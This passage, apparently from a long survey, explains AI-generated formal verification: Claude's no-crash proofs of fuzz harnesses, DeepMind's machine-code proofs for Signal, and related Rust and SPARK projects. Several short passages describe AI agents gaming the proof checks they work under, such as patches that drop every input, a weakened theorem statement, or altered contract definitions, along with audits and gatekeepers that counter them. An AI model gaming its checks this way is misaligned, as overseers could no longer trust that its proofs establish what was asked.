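With the packet harness, the agent would be unable to prove the condition 2 + i < n. To tell whether the program has a bug or the proof lacks an invariant, the agent needs either an invariant that implies the condition or an input that violates it. The three-byte packet from the first section violates it, and anyone can confirm the bug by running the harness on that packet.

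When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library. The pipeline compiles the new version and generates a new theorem, and Claude resumes the proof. The final theorem is therefore about the patched library. People who use the original version get no protection until its maintainers accept the patch or write their own.

An agent that can edit the program can also cheat easily, since a function that discarded every packet would satisfy the theorem. Anthropic and Theorem penalised patches to discourage this, gave extra credit for proofs about which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. For the repair in the first section, an agent could prove that the function behaves as before on every packet with 2 + len ≤ n, which it could not prove for a function that discards every packet.

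### Why the proofs are so long

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude wrote about 180 million lines of Rocq. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proof for a program of 18,000 instructions is about 600,000 lines long, or about 33 lines per instruction. The average across the 239 entry points is about 750,000 lines, so some of the proofs must be longer than 600,000 lines.

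Earlier proofs were shorter relative to the code. According to figures that Donaldson cites, CompCert has about 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler, or a little over five lines of proof per line of code. The ratio for seL4 is about 23. Both proofs establish much more about what the program does than a theorem that it does not crash.

Much of the difference comes from working with machine code. A line of C that copies one byte becomes several instructions, which calculate two addresses, load the byte and store it. The sanitizers add more instructions to check each access. The proof has to track the processor's registers and show that the program may use each address. The xv6 proof, which also covered machine code, needed even more, roughly 84 lines of kernel-specific Rocq per instruction. It had to handle several cores and interrupts, while OSS-Verify's programs run as a single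 thread.

Static linking makes the proofs longer because each program contains its own copy of any shared code it uses, such as the routines that allocate memory. Lim and colleagues list reusing proofs about shared code as one way to improve the method. Agents also tend to write longer proofs than necessary, as the shorter Lean version of the xv6 proof suggests.

Larger programs could be a problem. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large Isabelle developments in which the size of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement. If agents' proofs followed the same pattern, a statement ten times as large would need a proof a hundred times as long.

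These proofs are long, so generating them with a model and checking them in Rocq takes a lot of computation. Lim and colleagues say each proof must use fewer tokens before verification can become as routine as fuzzing. Each theorem also covers only one compiled file, so a new release of the library, or even a new version of the compiler, requires a new theorem. An agent may be able to adapt the old proof, as agents did for new versions of xv6.

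### What the proofs found that fuzzing had missed

The project found hundreds of bugs, including logic errors and buffer overflows. One of the overflows, CVE-2026-56132, was in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files.

Some of the bugs appear only when the input is tens of megabytes long. Fuzzers rarely find these because they usually keep inputs short so that they can run more tests. Suppose a parser reserves 100 bytes of memory for each item in a file and stores the total size in a 32-bit integer. The integer overflows at about 43 million items, which is a 43 MB file if each item takes up one byte. The parser then reserves far too little memory and writes past the end of it.

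A proof runs into this problem without anyone constructing a large file. To show that the writes are safe, the agent has to prove

100 × items < 2^32

and it cannot, because the theorem allows up to 64 million items. With a limit of 32 MB, the inequality would be true, the proof would succeed and the bug would remain. The limit is a parameter that anyone can raise, but doing so requires a new proof. A bug that needs a 100 MB file is outside the published theorems.

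Fuzzers had already tested the same entry points, so the new bugs are good evidence that the project examined them more thoroughly. It is less clear how many of the bugs required a proof. Claude found the Firefox vulnerabilities without proving anything, and might also have found some of the bugs in these libraries by reading the code.

### A file format and a programming language

Two other experiments aimed to prove more than the absence of crashes. In the first, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to RFC 1950, which defines the format. A zlib file consists of a short header, the compressed data and a checksum of the original data.

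The checksum uses two running totals, both kept as remainders after division by 65,521. The first starts at 1 and adds each byte. The second starts at 0 and adds the first total after every byte. Code that divided by 65,536 instead would never crash but would reject many valid files. Trying to prove that the code follows the RFC should expose that mistake, as long as the RFC is formalized accurately.

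In the second experiment, Claude wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and used Verus to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how CPython, the standard Python interpreter, behaves. Python has no official formal definition, so this description could be wrong. The researchers ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters, and OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases. The roughly 850 mismatches were known edge cases.

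These tests mainly checked the specification, because the proof had already established that the interpreter matched it. A disagreement with CPython would usually mean that the specification was wrong. The tests are only a sample, and they cover only the features that the random programs used.

### What the theorems leave out

The theorems cover RISC-V programs, while most servers and personal computers use x86 or Arm processors. A bug in the C source would often appear on all of these processors, so fixing it for RISC-V often fixes it for the others. But some libraries contain different code for different processors. The JSON parser simdjson, one of the verified libraries, has separate versions that use each processor's special instructions for handling many bytes at once. A proof about its RISC-V build therefore gives little assurance about the x86 version. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's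 Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) reports that others have started to work on x86 directly.

The model also leaves out threads, libraries loaded while a program runs, and hardware faults. Many servers use several threads, which can interfere with one another. Developers normally ship programs without sanitizers. According to Lim and colleagues, the pipeline can prove that different builds of a program behave the same way, which would help extend a result to an ordinary build.

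Only 32 of the 123 libraries had public proofs when Lim and colleagues examined them. Anyone can check those proofs with Rocq and read the theorems. For the other 91, outsiders have to take Anthropic's and Theorem's word that the proofs exist and that the theorems are the right ones, which loses one of the main advantages of machine-checked proof.

### The criticism in Pre-QED

Lim and colleagues, who have worked on fuzzing for a decade, argue that fuzzing harnesses make poor specifications. Developers write a harness to get random bytes into a library quickly. It usually calls a few functions in a fixed order with fixed settings. Other programs may use the same library differently.

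They illustrate this with a small library for reading a stream of data. A program opens the stream, reads from it as often as it likes and then closes it. The read function looks like this in simplified form:

```
read(h, buf, len):
    if h.pos >= h.cap: return 0
    if len > h.cap: len := h.cap
    copy len bytes from h.data[h.pos] to buf
    h.pos := h.pos + len
    return len
```

`h.cap` is the length of the stream and `h.pos` is the current position. The third line should limit `len` to the number of bytes that remain, `h.cap − h.pos`, but it uses the length of the whole stream.

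The harness opens a stream, makes one read of up to 64 bytes and closes it. On the first read, `h.pos` is 0, so the whole stream is still unread and the faulty limit happens to be correct. The theorem about this harness is therefore true for every input.

If a program reads a 64-byte stream in pieces of 40 bytes, the second read starts at position 40 and copies 40 more bytes, 16 of which lie past the end of the stream. The same thing happens with any stream longer than 40 bytes whose length is not a multiple of 40. An attacker who can choose the length of a message could therefore trigger the bug in an ordinary program. If the program sent the copied bytes back, the attacker would learn what was stored next to the message, as with Heartbleed.

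The library is invented, but narrow harnesses are common. The only OSS-Fuzz harness for casync, a file-synchronisation tool, reached 10% of its code, according to pwn.college's *All Projects*, a set of fuzzing exercises. Lim and colleagues studied 29 libraries with public OSS-Verify proofs and counted how many of the functions that each library offers to other programs appear in its harness. They also had AI agents write broader "verification harnesses" for the same libraries.

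| Library | Purpose | Functions in the fuzzing harness | Functions in the verification harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| zlib | Compression | 58.0% | 93.2% |
| bzip2 | Compression | 33.3% | 100% |
| libpcap | Capturing network traffic | 9.4% | 88.7% |
| cJSON | Reading and writing JSON data | 6.5% | 100% |
| pupnp | Finding and controlling devices on a local network | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| Average of all 29 | | 22.1% | 89.3% |

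These percentages can be misleadingly low or high. A single call to a parsing function may run a large part of a library, so 6.5% of cJSON's functions could account for much more than 6.5% of the code that handles an attacker's data. A harness can also call every function, but only in one order.

### Harnesses for every legal use

A verification harness reads its input as a list of instructions. For the stream library, one byte determines whether to open, read or close, and the next byte gives a length. The harness skips any step that would break the library's rules, such as reading from a closed stream, because a crash after such a step would be the caller's fault. The agents find these rules in the library's code and documentation, and write the rules about the order of steps in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. The researchers then review the harness.

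The OSS-Verify pipeline can turn this harness into a theorem without modification. For the faulty library, the theorem is false, and an attempt to prove it would lead to the bug. After a repair, the agent would need an invariant about the library's state between calls:

h.pos ≤ h.cap

The position is at most `h.cap` when the stream opens, because it starts at 0. A repaired read copies at most `h.cap − h.pos` bytes, so the new position is still at most `h.cap`. By induction, this invariant holds after any number of reads. The faulty version breaks it, because two 40-byte reads move the position to 80 in a 64-byte stream.

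Real libraries need far more complicated invariants, and the agent has to prove them about machine code. With a fuzzing harness, it can follow one fixed sequence of calls from a fresh state. Lim and colleagues released their harnesses as open challenges and have not proved the theorems they generate. Fuzzing with the harnesses found new bugs, so the missing proofs matter in practice.

The best reply to the criticism is that an attacker usually controls only the data, while the program's developer decides which library functions to call and in what order. If the program passes a file to a parser exactly as the harness does, a theorem about the harness covers the calls the program makes. For a different program, the developer can write a harness that makes the same calls as that program and run the same pipeline. As proofs become easier to produce, proving a separate theorem for each important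 program may be more practical than proving one theorem about every program that could use the library.

Broad harnesses can also have gaps. The example that Lim and colleagues print uses one byte for the stream's length, so it covers streams of at most 255 bytes. It also takes the read length modulo 64, so it never reads a full 64 bytes, although its own rules allow this. The original harness reads up to 64 bytes from streams of almost 64 MB. A bug that appears only on the second read of a stream longer than 255 bytes would escape both harnesses. The example is only an illustration and its limits are easy to fix, but Rocq would accept a proof about it without warning that legal uses were missing.

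This reply is a better defense of the theorems than of the word "verified". Smith's headline says that Claude wrote the proofs "to verify 123 open source libraries", and a reader could easily conclude that any program can use those libraries safely. EconoTimes' headline, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), is much closer to what Claude proved. A developer who relies on one of the theorems has to compare the harness with their own program, including the order of the calls and the settings.

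For the largest libraries, even reviewing a broad harness may be too much work. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which encrypt internet connections, because they judged that a harness covering the more than 2,000 functions in each would be too long for people to review properly.

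## Signal's encryption code proved down to machine instructions

In November 2026, Google DeepMind published theorems about secrecy for the messaging app Signal. Encryption code needs such theorems because a program proved never to crash could still send every message unencrypted. AI agents wrote the proofs in Lean, using a system called AlphaProof Code. The theorems concern the compiled code of libsignal, Signal's own implementation of the protocol that encrypts its messages.

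*Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED report that Google Messages and WhatsApp rely on the same cryptography as Signal. But *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* points out that the proofs establish nothing new about WhatsApp, because it runs its own software.

### How Signal changes its keys

Two people who want to exchange encrypted messages must first agree on a shared secret key, while an attacker may be watching the network. In the classic method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, Alice picks a secret number a and sends g^a. Bob picks b and sends g^b. Both can then compute g^(ab). The arithmetic uses a mathematical structure where nobody knows a fast way to find a from g^a on an ordinary computer. A large quantum computer could do it, so someone who records the exchange today might be able to read the messages years later.

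Signal's handshake, PQXDH, therefore adds a second secret, s, which one phone sends to the other under an encryption method designed to resist quantum computers. In simplified form, the resulting key is

K = H(g^(ab), s)

where H is a hash function, which scrambles its inputs in a way that nobody knows how to reverse. An attacker needs both secrets to compute K.

After the handshake, a mechanism called a ratchet gives every message a new key. Each phone hashes its current key to get the next, then deletes the old one. A thief who steals the fifth key cannot reverse the hash to find the fourth, so earlier messages stay secret, a property called forward secrecy.

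Hashing does not protect later messages, because the thief can compute the sixth key as easily as the phones can. The phones therefore keep running new Diffie–Hellman exchanges and mixing the results into their keys. A thief who only listens to the next exchange cannot compute the keys that follow it. This guarantee, called post-compromise security, does not hold if the thief tampers with that exchange by substituting their own values.

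Signal calls this combination the Double Ratchet. In October 2025 it announced another ratchet, SPQR, whose regular exchanges use quantum-resistant encryption. Signal mixes SPQR's output with that of the Double Ratchet and calls the result the Triple Ratchet.

### The parts of AlphaProof Code

*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) describes a system that starts with specifications. Researchers worked with several AI models to express Signal's security goals in Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. A goal such as forward secrecy has no meaning until someone states what the attacker can do. Here the attacker controls the network and Signal's servers, and can also steal long-term keys or one party's entire current state.

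The next part is a model of AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set found in most phones. It defines what each instruction does to the processor's registers and memory. For example, an instruction that adds two registers produces their sum modulo 2^64. The team compiled libsignal version 0.105.4 with the standard Rust compiler and reasoned about the resulting Linux executable, so, as with xv6, nobody has to trust the compiler.

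A team of prover agents running on Google's Gemini Carbon model then wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean, by the paper's count, without a person writing any of the proof. Kohli and Chaudhuri's announcement gives over three million lines in its summary but over six million in its main text.

The last part is a gatekeeper that accepts a proof only if Lean's checker confirms that the proof establishes the approved specification. If an agent weakened the statement, as Spiwack's agent did, the gatekeeper would reject the proof because it was for a different theorem.

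Nobody has to read all six million lines, but the proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that must be correct. According to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* (2026), about 18,000 of these are specifications and definitions, and about 8,000 describe the behaviour of machine code. At 100 lines an hour, one person would need more than six working weeks to read all 26,000.

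The agents also audited the finished work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for closer human review. If "codebase" means all 6.5 million lines, 1% is 65,000 lines, which is more than the whole trusted part. The audit saves a lot of time, but Lean cannot check it. If an agent missed a misleading definition, it would leave that definition out of the 1%, and only experts reviewing the specifications themselves could then catch it.

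Five people finished the proof work in four weeks, or about 100 person-days. That is roughly half the upper estimate for xv6, although the xv6 figure includes building the framework and the Signal figure may not include building AlphaProof Code. The amount of computing used is unknown, but Google told WIRED that the method is computationally demanding.

*Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) gives the size of the verified code as 560 KB. An AArch64 instruction takes up four bytes, so if all of that were instructions, there would be about 140,000 of them, with about 46 lines of Lean for each. OSS-Verify needed about 33 lines of Rocq per instruction to show that one program does not crash.

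### Joining a design to a program

Most security proofs about protocols concern the design, and researchers had already studied Signal's design closely. *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* (Bhargavan, 2025) describes how Cryspen, a company that verifies cryptographic software, helped Signal analyse and improve PQXDH from 2023 and worked on SPQR before its release. In *Automated formal analysis of Signal's Double Ratchet*, Cheval, Jacomme and Richards (2026) analysed all the features of the Double Ratchet, including its handling of messages that arrive out of order. They proved post-compromise security, but also found attacks and proposed fixes. Those attacks need not conflict with DeepMind's theorems, because a protocol can have one security property and lack another.

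A sound design doesn't protect anyone if the program departs from it, for instance by using the same key twice or skipping a signature check. To extend a proof about the design to the program, someone has to show that the program follows the design.

If the program sends exactly the bytes the design specifies for every input and every choice of random numbers, an attacker who sees only the network traffic learns no more from the program than from the design. seL4's abstract specification allowed scheduling choices that could leak a secret, but this program has no such choices once the random numbers are fixed.

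The argument covers only what the attacker sees in the model, so it does not rule out timing leaks.

DeepMind says in its announcement that nobody had previously formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like Signal by any method. Chaudhuri and colleagues make the narrower claim that theirs are the first proofs to connect protocol-level security guarantees with the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Their claim is easier to defend because Cryspen's earlier work covered SPQR's implementation as well as its design.

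### Symbolic proofs

A symbolic proof assumes that the cryptography is perfect. Messages are expressions instead of strings of bits, and the attacker can combine them only according to fixed rules. If enc(K, m) stands for the message m encrypted with the key K, the rules might include:

- from K and enc(K, m), obtain m
- from a and g^b, obtain g^(ab)
- from x and y, obtain H(x, y)

The attacker starts with everything sent over the network, plus any stolen keys, and applies the rules as often as they like. A secrecy theorem states that they never obtain the secret.

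A further rule, which lets the attacker obtain a from g^a, can represent a quantum computer. In the simplified handshake, the attacker sees g^a and g^b on the network. They can use the new rule to obtain a, then the Diffie–Hellman rule to obtain g^(ab). But they also need s to compute K. The only message that contains s is encrypted, and only the recipient has the key to decrypt it. No rule lets the attacker obtain s, so they cannot compute K.

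The real handshake has more keys and messages, but symbolic proofs about it use this kind of reasoning. DeepMind's symbolic theorem shows that the handshake secret stays hidden even from a future attacker with a quantum computer.

In a symbolic model, the attacker either has a whole secret or knows nothing about it. A real encryption method might reveal the first half of a key or make one guess slightly more likely than another, but the model cannot represent these partial leaks. A symbolic theorem therefore doesn't establish how well the program protects the actual bytes.

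### Computational proofs

In a computational proof, messages are strings of bits and the attacker is any algorithm with limited computing power. Since the attacker could always make a lucky guess, the theorem bounds its chance of success.

Cryptographers usually define secrecy through a game. A fair coin decides whether the attacker receives the real key or a random string of the same length, and the attacker has to say which it is. Blind guessing succeeds half the time, so the attacker's advantage is

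Adv(A) = |Pr[A answers correctly] − 1/2|

Nobody has proved that finding a from g^a is hard, so the theorem has to take that or something similar as an assumption. The proof then changes the game in small steps. For a handshake that uses only Diffie–Hellman, it could go like this:

1. Replace g^(ab) with a random value. If this changed the attacker's chance of success by more than a tiny amount ε₁, the attacker's algorithm could tell g^(ab) from a random value, which the assumption rules out.
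2. Replace the output of the hash function with a random string. By a similar assumption about the hash, this changes the chance by at most ε₂.
3. The "real" key is now a random string too. The two cases are identical, so the attacker's advantage is zero.

Working backwards, the advantage in the original game was at most ε₁ + ε₂. If a conversation uses n keys and the proof repeats these steps for each, the bound becomes

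Adv(A) ≤ n × (ε₁ + ε₂)

If there are about a million (2^20) keys and ε₁ and ε₂ are both 2^−100, the advantage is at most 2^−79, or about one in 6 × 10^23. The values of ε depend on how much computation the attacker can do. A quantum computer would make ε₁ large, so the bound would no longer guarantee anything.

DeepMind's computational theorems apply only to attackers with conventional computers. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the theorems cover PQXDH together with the Triple Ratchet and depend on stated assumptions about the underlying cryptographic functions.

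| Property | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of the handshake | Future quantum computer | Symbolic proof |
| Confidentiality and authenticity of messages | Conventional computers | Computational proof |
| Forward secrecy and post-compromise security | Conventional computers | Computational proof |
| The extra quantum-resistant recovery that SPQR should provide | Quantum computer | Not proved |

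The recovery in the last row is the main reason for adding SPQR. The Triple Ratchet proof shows only that mixing in SPQR makes the protocol no weaker than the Double Ratchet, so the proof would also hold if SPQR contributed nothing. Signal describes SPQR as provably giving both forward secrecy and post-compromise security against quantum attackers, so the missing step is a proof that connects this guarantee to the compiled code.

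### Two restored bugs

DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the code it verified, but a specification too weak to exclude anything would have given the same result. To check for this, the team put two long-fixed libsignal bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. For each bug, AlphaProof Code produced a machine-checked proof that the compiled program violated one of the symbolic security theorems.

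This is much better evidence than failing to prove the theorem would have been. The test also shows that the symbolic specifications are strong enough to rule out at least two mistakes that real programmers made.

The test is less informative about the mistakes they might miss, because the researchers knew about both bugs beforehand and two is a small sample. It also did not show what the computational specifications can detect. In a harder test, another team would insert its own bugs after the specifications were final.

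### What the theorems leave out

DeepMind verified the executable of a small command-line program that links to libsignal, sets up one-to-one sessions and exchanges messages. Chaudhuri and colleagues did not verify the Android and iOS apps directly, and expect the results to carry over only if the apps run the protocol code unchanged. Lim and colleagues found the same kind of gap between a fuzzing harness and the programs that use a library. For example, an app that passed the wrong contact's key to libsignal would send a correctly encrypted message to the wrong person.

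The proofs don't cover key generation. If a faulty generator could produce only 30,000 different keys, an attacker could try them all, even though the theorems would still be true. The machine-code theorems also assume that each person uses a single device and that both already have each other's correct identity keys, so they don't cover a first conversation in which an attacker poses as the other person. The proofs also leave out group chats, Signal's servers and sealed sender, which hides who sent a message.

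The proofs assume an attacker who cannot measure timing or power use, and they do not cover every secret in the phone's memory. The second omission affects forward secrecy, which depends on phones deleting old keys. If a program deleted an old key from the protocol's state but left a copy elsewhere in memory, a thief who read the whole memory could find it.

Anyone can inspect the specifications and run Lean on the proofs, because DeepMind has published both. *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats and a US grand jury subpoena* found no independent reproduction as of 14 November, four days after the release.

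### Standards as specifications

DeepMind's proofs also specify how the basic cryptographic functions (encryption, hashing and key exchange) should behave, but assume that the code for them behaves that way. Other groups are proving that code for such functions meets its specification. Unlike most programmers, they already have much of the specification they need, because public standards define most cryptographic functions precisely.

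ML-KEM, a standard for quantum-resistant key exchange, provides a small example. It uses arithmetic modulo 3,329, so its code constantly needs the remainder after dividing a number by 3,329. On some processors, division takes longer for some numbers than for others, which could leak a secret. A programmer might avoid division with this formula:

r = x − 3329 × floor(20159 × x / 2^26)

Dividing by 2^26 is a bit shift, which takes the same time for every number. The specification is one line, r = x mod 3329, but the code looks nothing like it.

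The method works because 20159 / 2^26 is slightly larger than 1/3329. The error in the estimated quotient is

x × 447 / (2^26 × 3329)

The estimate rounds down to the correct quotient whenever its error is less than 1/3329, which is true for every x up to 150,131. The formula is therefore correct for every 16-bit number. It first fails at x = 153,133, where it gives −1 instead of 3,328. A programmer who used it on slightly larger numbers could easily miss the mistake, because it gives the right answer for nearly all of them.

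A computer could test every 16-bit number in this example, but the elliptic-curve code for Signal's Diffie–Hellman exchanges works with numbers of about 255 bits, and only a proof can cover them all.

Standards supply less of the specification for a whole protocol. They can define the messages and keys, but someone still has to decide what secrecy means and which keys an attacker may steal. DeepMind's specifications and definitions ran to 18,000 lines, even though cryptographers had studied the protocol for years.

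### SymCrypt and Aeneas

Windows and the Azure cloud use SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library. In June 2025 the company announced that it would write new algorithms for the library in Rust and formally verify them. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes how engineers formalise a standard in Lean, then prove that the optimised code matches it. The first releases include the SHA-3 hash functions and ML-KEM.

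A tool called Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean. Rust's rules about ownership make the translation much simpler than it would be for C. Consider a Rust function that adds 1 to a 32-bit number stored at x:

```
fn bump(x: &mut u32) {
    *x = *x + 1;
}
```

As long as `bump` can change x, Rust prevents any other part of the program from using x. Aeneas can therefore ignore where x sits in memory and translate `bump` into an ordinary mathematical function. The function takes a number and returns that number plus 1, or an error if the result does not fit in 32 bits. The xv6 agents had to prove ownership of each piece of memory, but here Rust's compiler has already done most of that work.

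A proof about the translated code has to show that the error never occurs, so the program never halts unexpectedly, and that the result matches the standard. AI agents write these proofs. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports 237,000 lines of Lean for 16,700 lines of Rust, or about 14 lines of Lean per line of Rust.

Engineers don't have to use a special subset of Rust that suits the prover, according to slides from Lean (2026). They keep optimising the code for particular processors, and the proofs change with it. Son Ho, who works on SymCrypt at Microsoft, says in the slides, "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." For a library that changes often, proofs that keep up with the code may be more useful than a proof about one compiled file.

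### Libraries already in use

CryptoProver, an AI system from August 2026, works on Rust libraries already in production. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes how it verified two of them in Verus without changing their executable code. One was curve25519-dalek, an elliptic-curve library that Signal uses. The other was RustCrypto's ChaCha20 cipher implementation, which nobody had verified before.

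People supply contracts for the functions that other programs can call, along with a fixed set of trusted definitions and mathematical facts. The agent writes specifications for the internal functions and proves that the code meets both the specifications and the contracts. Once people had supplied these inputs, the agent's work took hours.

A reader can mostly ignore the internal specifications, because if the agent describes an internal function wrongly, the proof of that function or of one that relies on it should fail. But the agent could also add an assumption or change a definition that a contract depends on. The paper warns that Verus's acceptance alone does not show that the agent preserved the intended claim. Somebody has to compare the contracts and assumptions before and after the agent's changes, much as DeepMind's gatekeeper compares each proof with the approved specification.

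Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026), in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, used an approach closer to Microsoft's for eight pieces of code from Plonky3 and RISC Zero, projects that let one computer show another that it has done a computation correctly. They translated the Rust code with Aeneas or a similar tool, Hax, and took their specifications from shared Lean libraries of cryptographic mathematics. AI provers then worked on the remaining goals. Such libraries could provide specifications for newer cryptography, as published standards do for ML-KEM.

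The Beneficial AI Foundation and Lean's developers also chose to verify Signal at the source level. *Software Verification in Lean* (Bhargavan, 2026) reports that they announced Signal Shot in April 2026 as a challenge to the wider community. The foundation has been working on curve25519-dalek in both Lean and Verus, and has prepared a plan for PQXDH and translations of SPQR. Its public map of the curve25519-dalek code shows volunteers which functions have proofs, which still need them, and how the functions depend on one another. DeepMind used five people and a large amount of computing to reach a proof about the whole one-to-one protocol sooner, but the foundation's work includes code that DeepMind assumed was correct.

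### Source code or machine code

A proof about source code is shorter and easier to maintain than one about machine instructions, and it applies to every processor the program is compiled for, as long as the compiler is correct. But its users have to trust the Rust compiler and, for SymCrypt, Aeneas's translation.

Source-level tools can also miss the fastest code. Like simdjson, curve25519-dalek has separate versions for particular processors, and CryptoProver verified only the portable one.

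DeepMind's proofs cover the instructions that the processor executes, so they don't depend on the compiler being correct. They also cover any Rust code marked "unsafe" in the verified paths, which Aeneas cannot translate. But, like OSS-Verify's proofs, they apply only to one executable for one kind of processor.

Machine code is also the best place to prove that running time does not reveal a key, since compilers can introduce timing leaks. DeepMind did not cover timing, but Amazon has proved this property for some of its cryptographic assembly code. Slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) list 36 proofs about ML-KEM and 27 about ML-DSA, a standard for digital signatures. The proofs are written in the HOL Light proof assistant and cover correctness, memory safety and constant running time on Arm and Intel-type processors. Amazon uses a more automated tool to check memory safety in the same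 libraries' C code.

Proofs of this kind cannot yet replace DeepMind's assumptions about cryptographic functions, though that would be a natural next step. Amazon's proofs cover different libraries from the ones libsignal uses. CryptoProver's proofs cover a library that Signal does use, but they verify its source code, so combining them with DeepMind's would mean trusting the compiler for that library. They are also written in Verus, so someone would have to show that the Verus contracts imply what the Lean proofs assume.

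## New security software written and proved by a coding agent

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a project in which a coding agent worked from published standards to write a new collection of security software, including its specifications, tests and proof annotations. A person supervised the agent but wrote no code. The proofs about xv6, the OSS-Fuzz libraries and Signal, by contrast, concern programs that people had already written.

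The collection has 77,700 lines and is designed to run without an operating system. It includes conventional and quantum-resistant cryptographic algorithms, the TLS 1.3 protocol that protects web connections, and a parser for X.509 certificates, which websites use to prove their identity. It also has prototypes of SSH (for logging in to remote machines), IKEv2 (for setting up virtual private networks) and a client for the Matrix messaging network. People, rather than the coding agent, wrote the code and supplied the specification for one hash map.

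### Contracts and obligations

The agent wrote in SPARK, a restricted form of the Ada programming language. SPARK leaves out features that make programs hard to analyse, and programmers attach contracts, mainly preconditions and postconditions, to their procedures. This procedure is adapted from AdaCore's *Basic Examples*, by the company that develops SPARK's tools:

```
procedure Increment (X : in out Integer) with
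  Pre  => X < Integer'Last,
  Post => X = X'Old + 1
is
begin
   X := X + 1;
end Increment;
```

`Integer'Last` is the largest 32-bit signed integer, 2^31 − 1, and `X'Old` is the value of X before the call. SPARK's proof tool, GNATprove, turns the procedure into obligations, formulas that must be true for every input. One of them is that the addition does not overflow:

if −2^31 ≤ X < 2^31 − 1, then −2^31 ≤ X + 1 ≤ 2^31 − 1

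Another obligation is that the postcondition holds at the end. GNATprove sends each obligation to automatic solvers such as Z3. Without the precondition, the overflow obligation is false, and GNATprove reports X = 2^31 − 1 as a counterexample.

GNATprove must also prove that the precondition holds at every call to `Increment`. It normally analyses each procedure separately and uses only the procedure's contract when checking callers. Without the postcondition, it could not prove that two calls in a row are safe, even with X starting at zero, because the contract would place no limit on X after the first call.

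Many obligations need no contract. AdaCore's *Proof of Program Integrity* shows that the assignment `A (I + J) := P / Q` can fail in five ways. I + J may overflow or fall outside the array, Q may be zero, the quotient may overflow, and the result may be negative when the array holds only natural numbers. GNATprove checks for all of these automatically, and in the packet example from the first section it would have generated the bounds on each read and write.

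As with Dafny, the solvers sometimes need extra annotations to prove a true statement. In another of AdaCore's examples, the solvers could not prove that if a number divides both A − B and B, it also divides A. Cryptography uses a lot of arithmetic with remainders, so proofs about it need many such annotations.

*Verifying LLM-Generated Code in the Context of Software Verification with Ada/SPARK* (Cramer and McIntyre, 2025) describes an earlier system that used language models only to add such annotations to existing programs. It completed the proof for 50.7% of its benchmark. Philipp's agent could also change the program when a proof failed. GNATprove eventually discharged 49,280 proof obligations for the collection.

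### Levels of assurance

That total is a poor measure of how much the proofs establish, because a program with weak contracts can also have thousands of obligations. AdaCore illustrates the problem with a procedure that should swap X and Y:

```
X := Y;
Y := X;
```

Both variables end up with the old value of Y. GNATprove warns that the program never uses the initial value of X, but it reports no error, because nothing in the code can crash and no contract requires a swap. Once the programmer adds the postcondition that X = Y'Old and Y = X'Old, GNATprove finds a counterexample.

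AdaCore and the technology company Thales therefore defined levels of assurance for SPARK projects. At the lowest level, Stone, the code only has to stay within the SPARK language. *Co-Developing Programs and Their Proof of Correctness* (Chapman, Dross and colleagues, 2024) describes the other four levels and gives examples of each.

| Level | What the analysis establishes | Example |
|---|---|---|
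| Bronze | The program never reads a variable before giving it a value, and different names do not unexpectedly refer to the same memory | The most critical systems of the Eurofighter Typhoon, at first |
| Silver | No run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside an array | iFACTS, a set of tools for UK air traffic controllers |
| Gold | Silver, plus chosen properties of what the program does | SPARKNaCl, a cryptographic library |
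| Platinum | Every procedure meets a full functional specification | The most critical part of SHOLIS, which helps helicopters operate safely from naval ships |

Philipp's agent proved functional correctness for selected cryptographic algorithms and only the absence of run-time errors for the rest of the code, including the protocols. The published line counts treat the cryptographic library as a single unit, so readers cannot calculate exactly how much of the code was proved functionally correct.

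Silver seems to account for most of the work, judging by the number of obligations. Philipp's collection has about 0.63 obligations per line, close to the 0.6 in iFACTS, which aimed for Silver and had 120,000 obligations for 200,000 lines.

Silver is still valuable for code that handles an attacker's data. In a TLS library, the missing length check behind Heartbleed would leave a proof obligation unproved. But with proof only to Silver, a certificate parser could misread an expiry date, and a TLS client could accept a forged certificate.

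### The estimated saving

Philipp estimates that supervising the agent cost roughly 20 to 40 times less than comparable verification by hand, but calls the figure illustrative only. Nobody verified this collection by hand, so the cost of doing so must be inferred from other work, and the estimate depends heavily on which work is considered comparable.

A baseline taken from functional correctness proofs would exaggerate the effort saved on most of Philipp's code. The seL4 team, for example, proved functional correctness in an interactive proof assistant at a rate of half a person-day per line. At that rate, 77,700 lines would take about 39,000 person-days, or more than 170 working years. Chapman and colleagues, by contrast, regard Silver as a relatively small extra investment for SPARK developers.

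The estimate also covers only the cost of supervision, not the model's computing cost. It is reasonable evidence that one supervised agent can do work that would otherwise require a team, but a budget should not rely heavily on the exact ratio.

### An encoder with the wrong number of bits

Some serious defects passed GNATprove. Philipp says that known-answer tests, interoperability tests and human review of the specifications caught them. A known-answer test compares a program's output with the published result for a fixed input, and an interoperability test connects the program to one that other people wrote.

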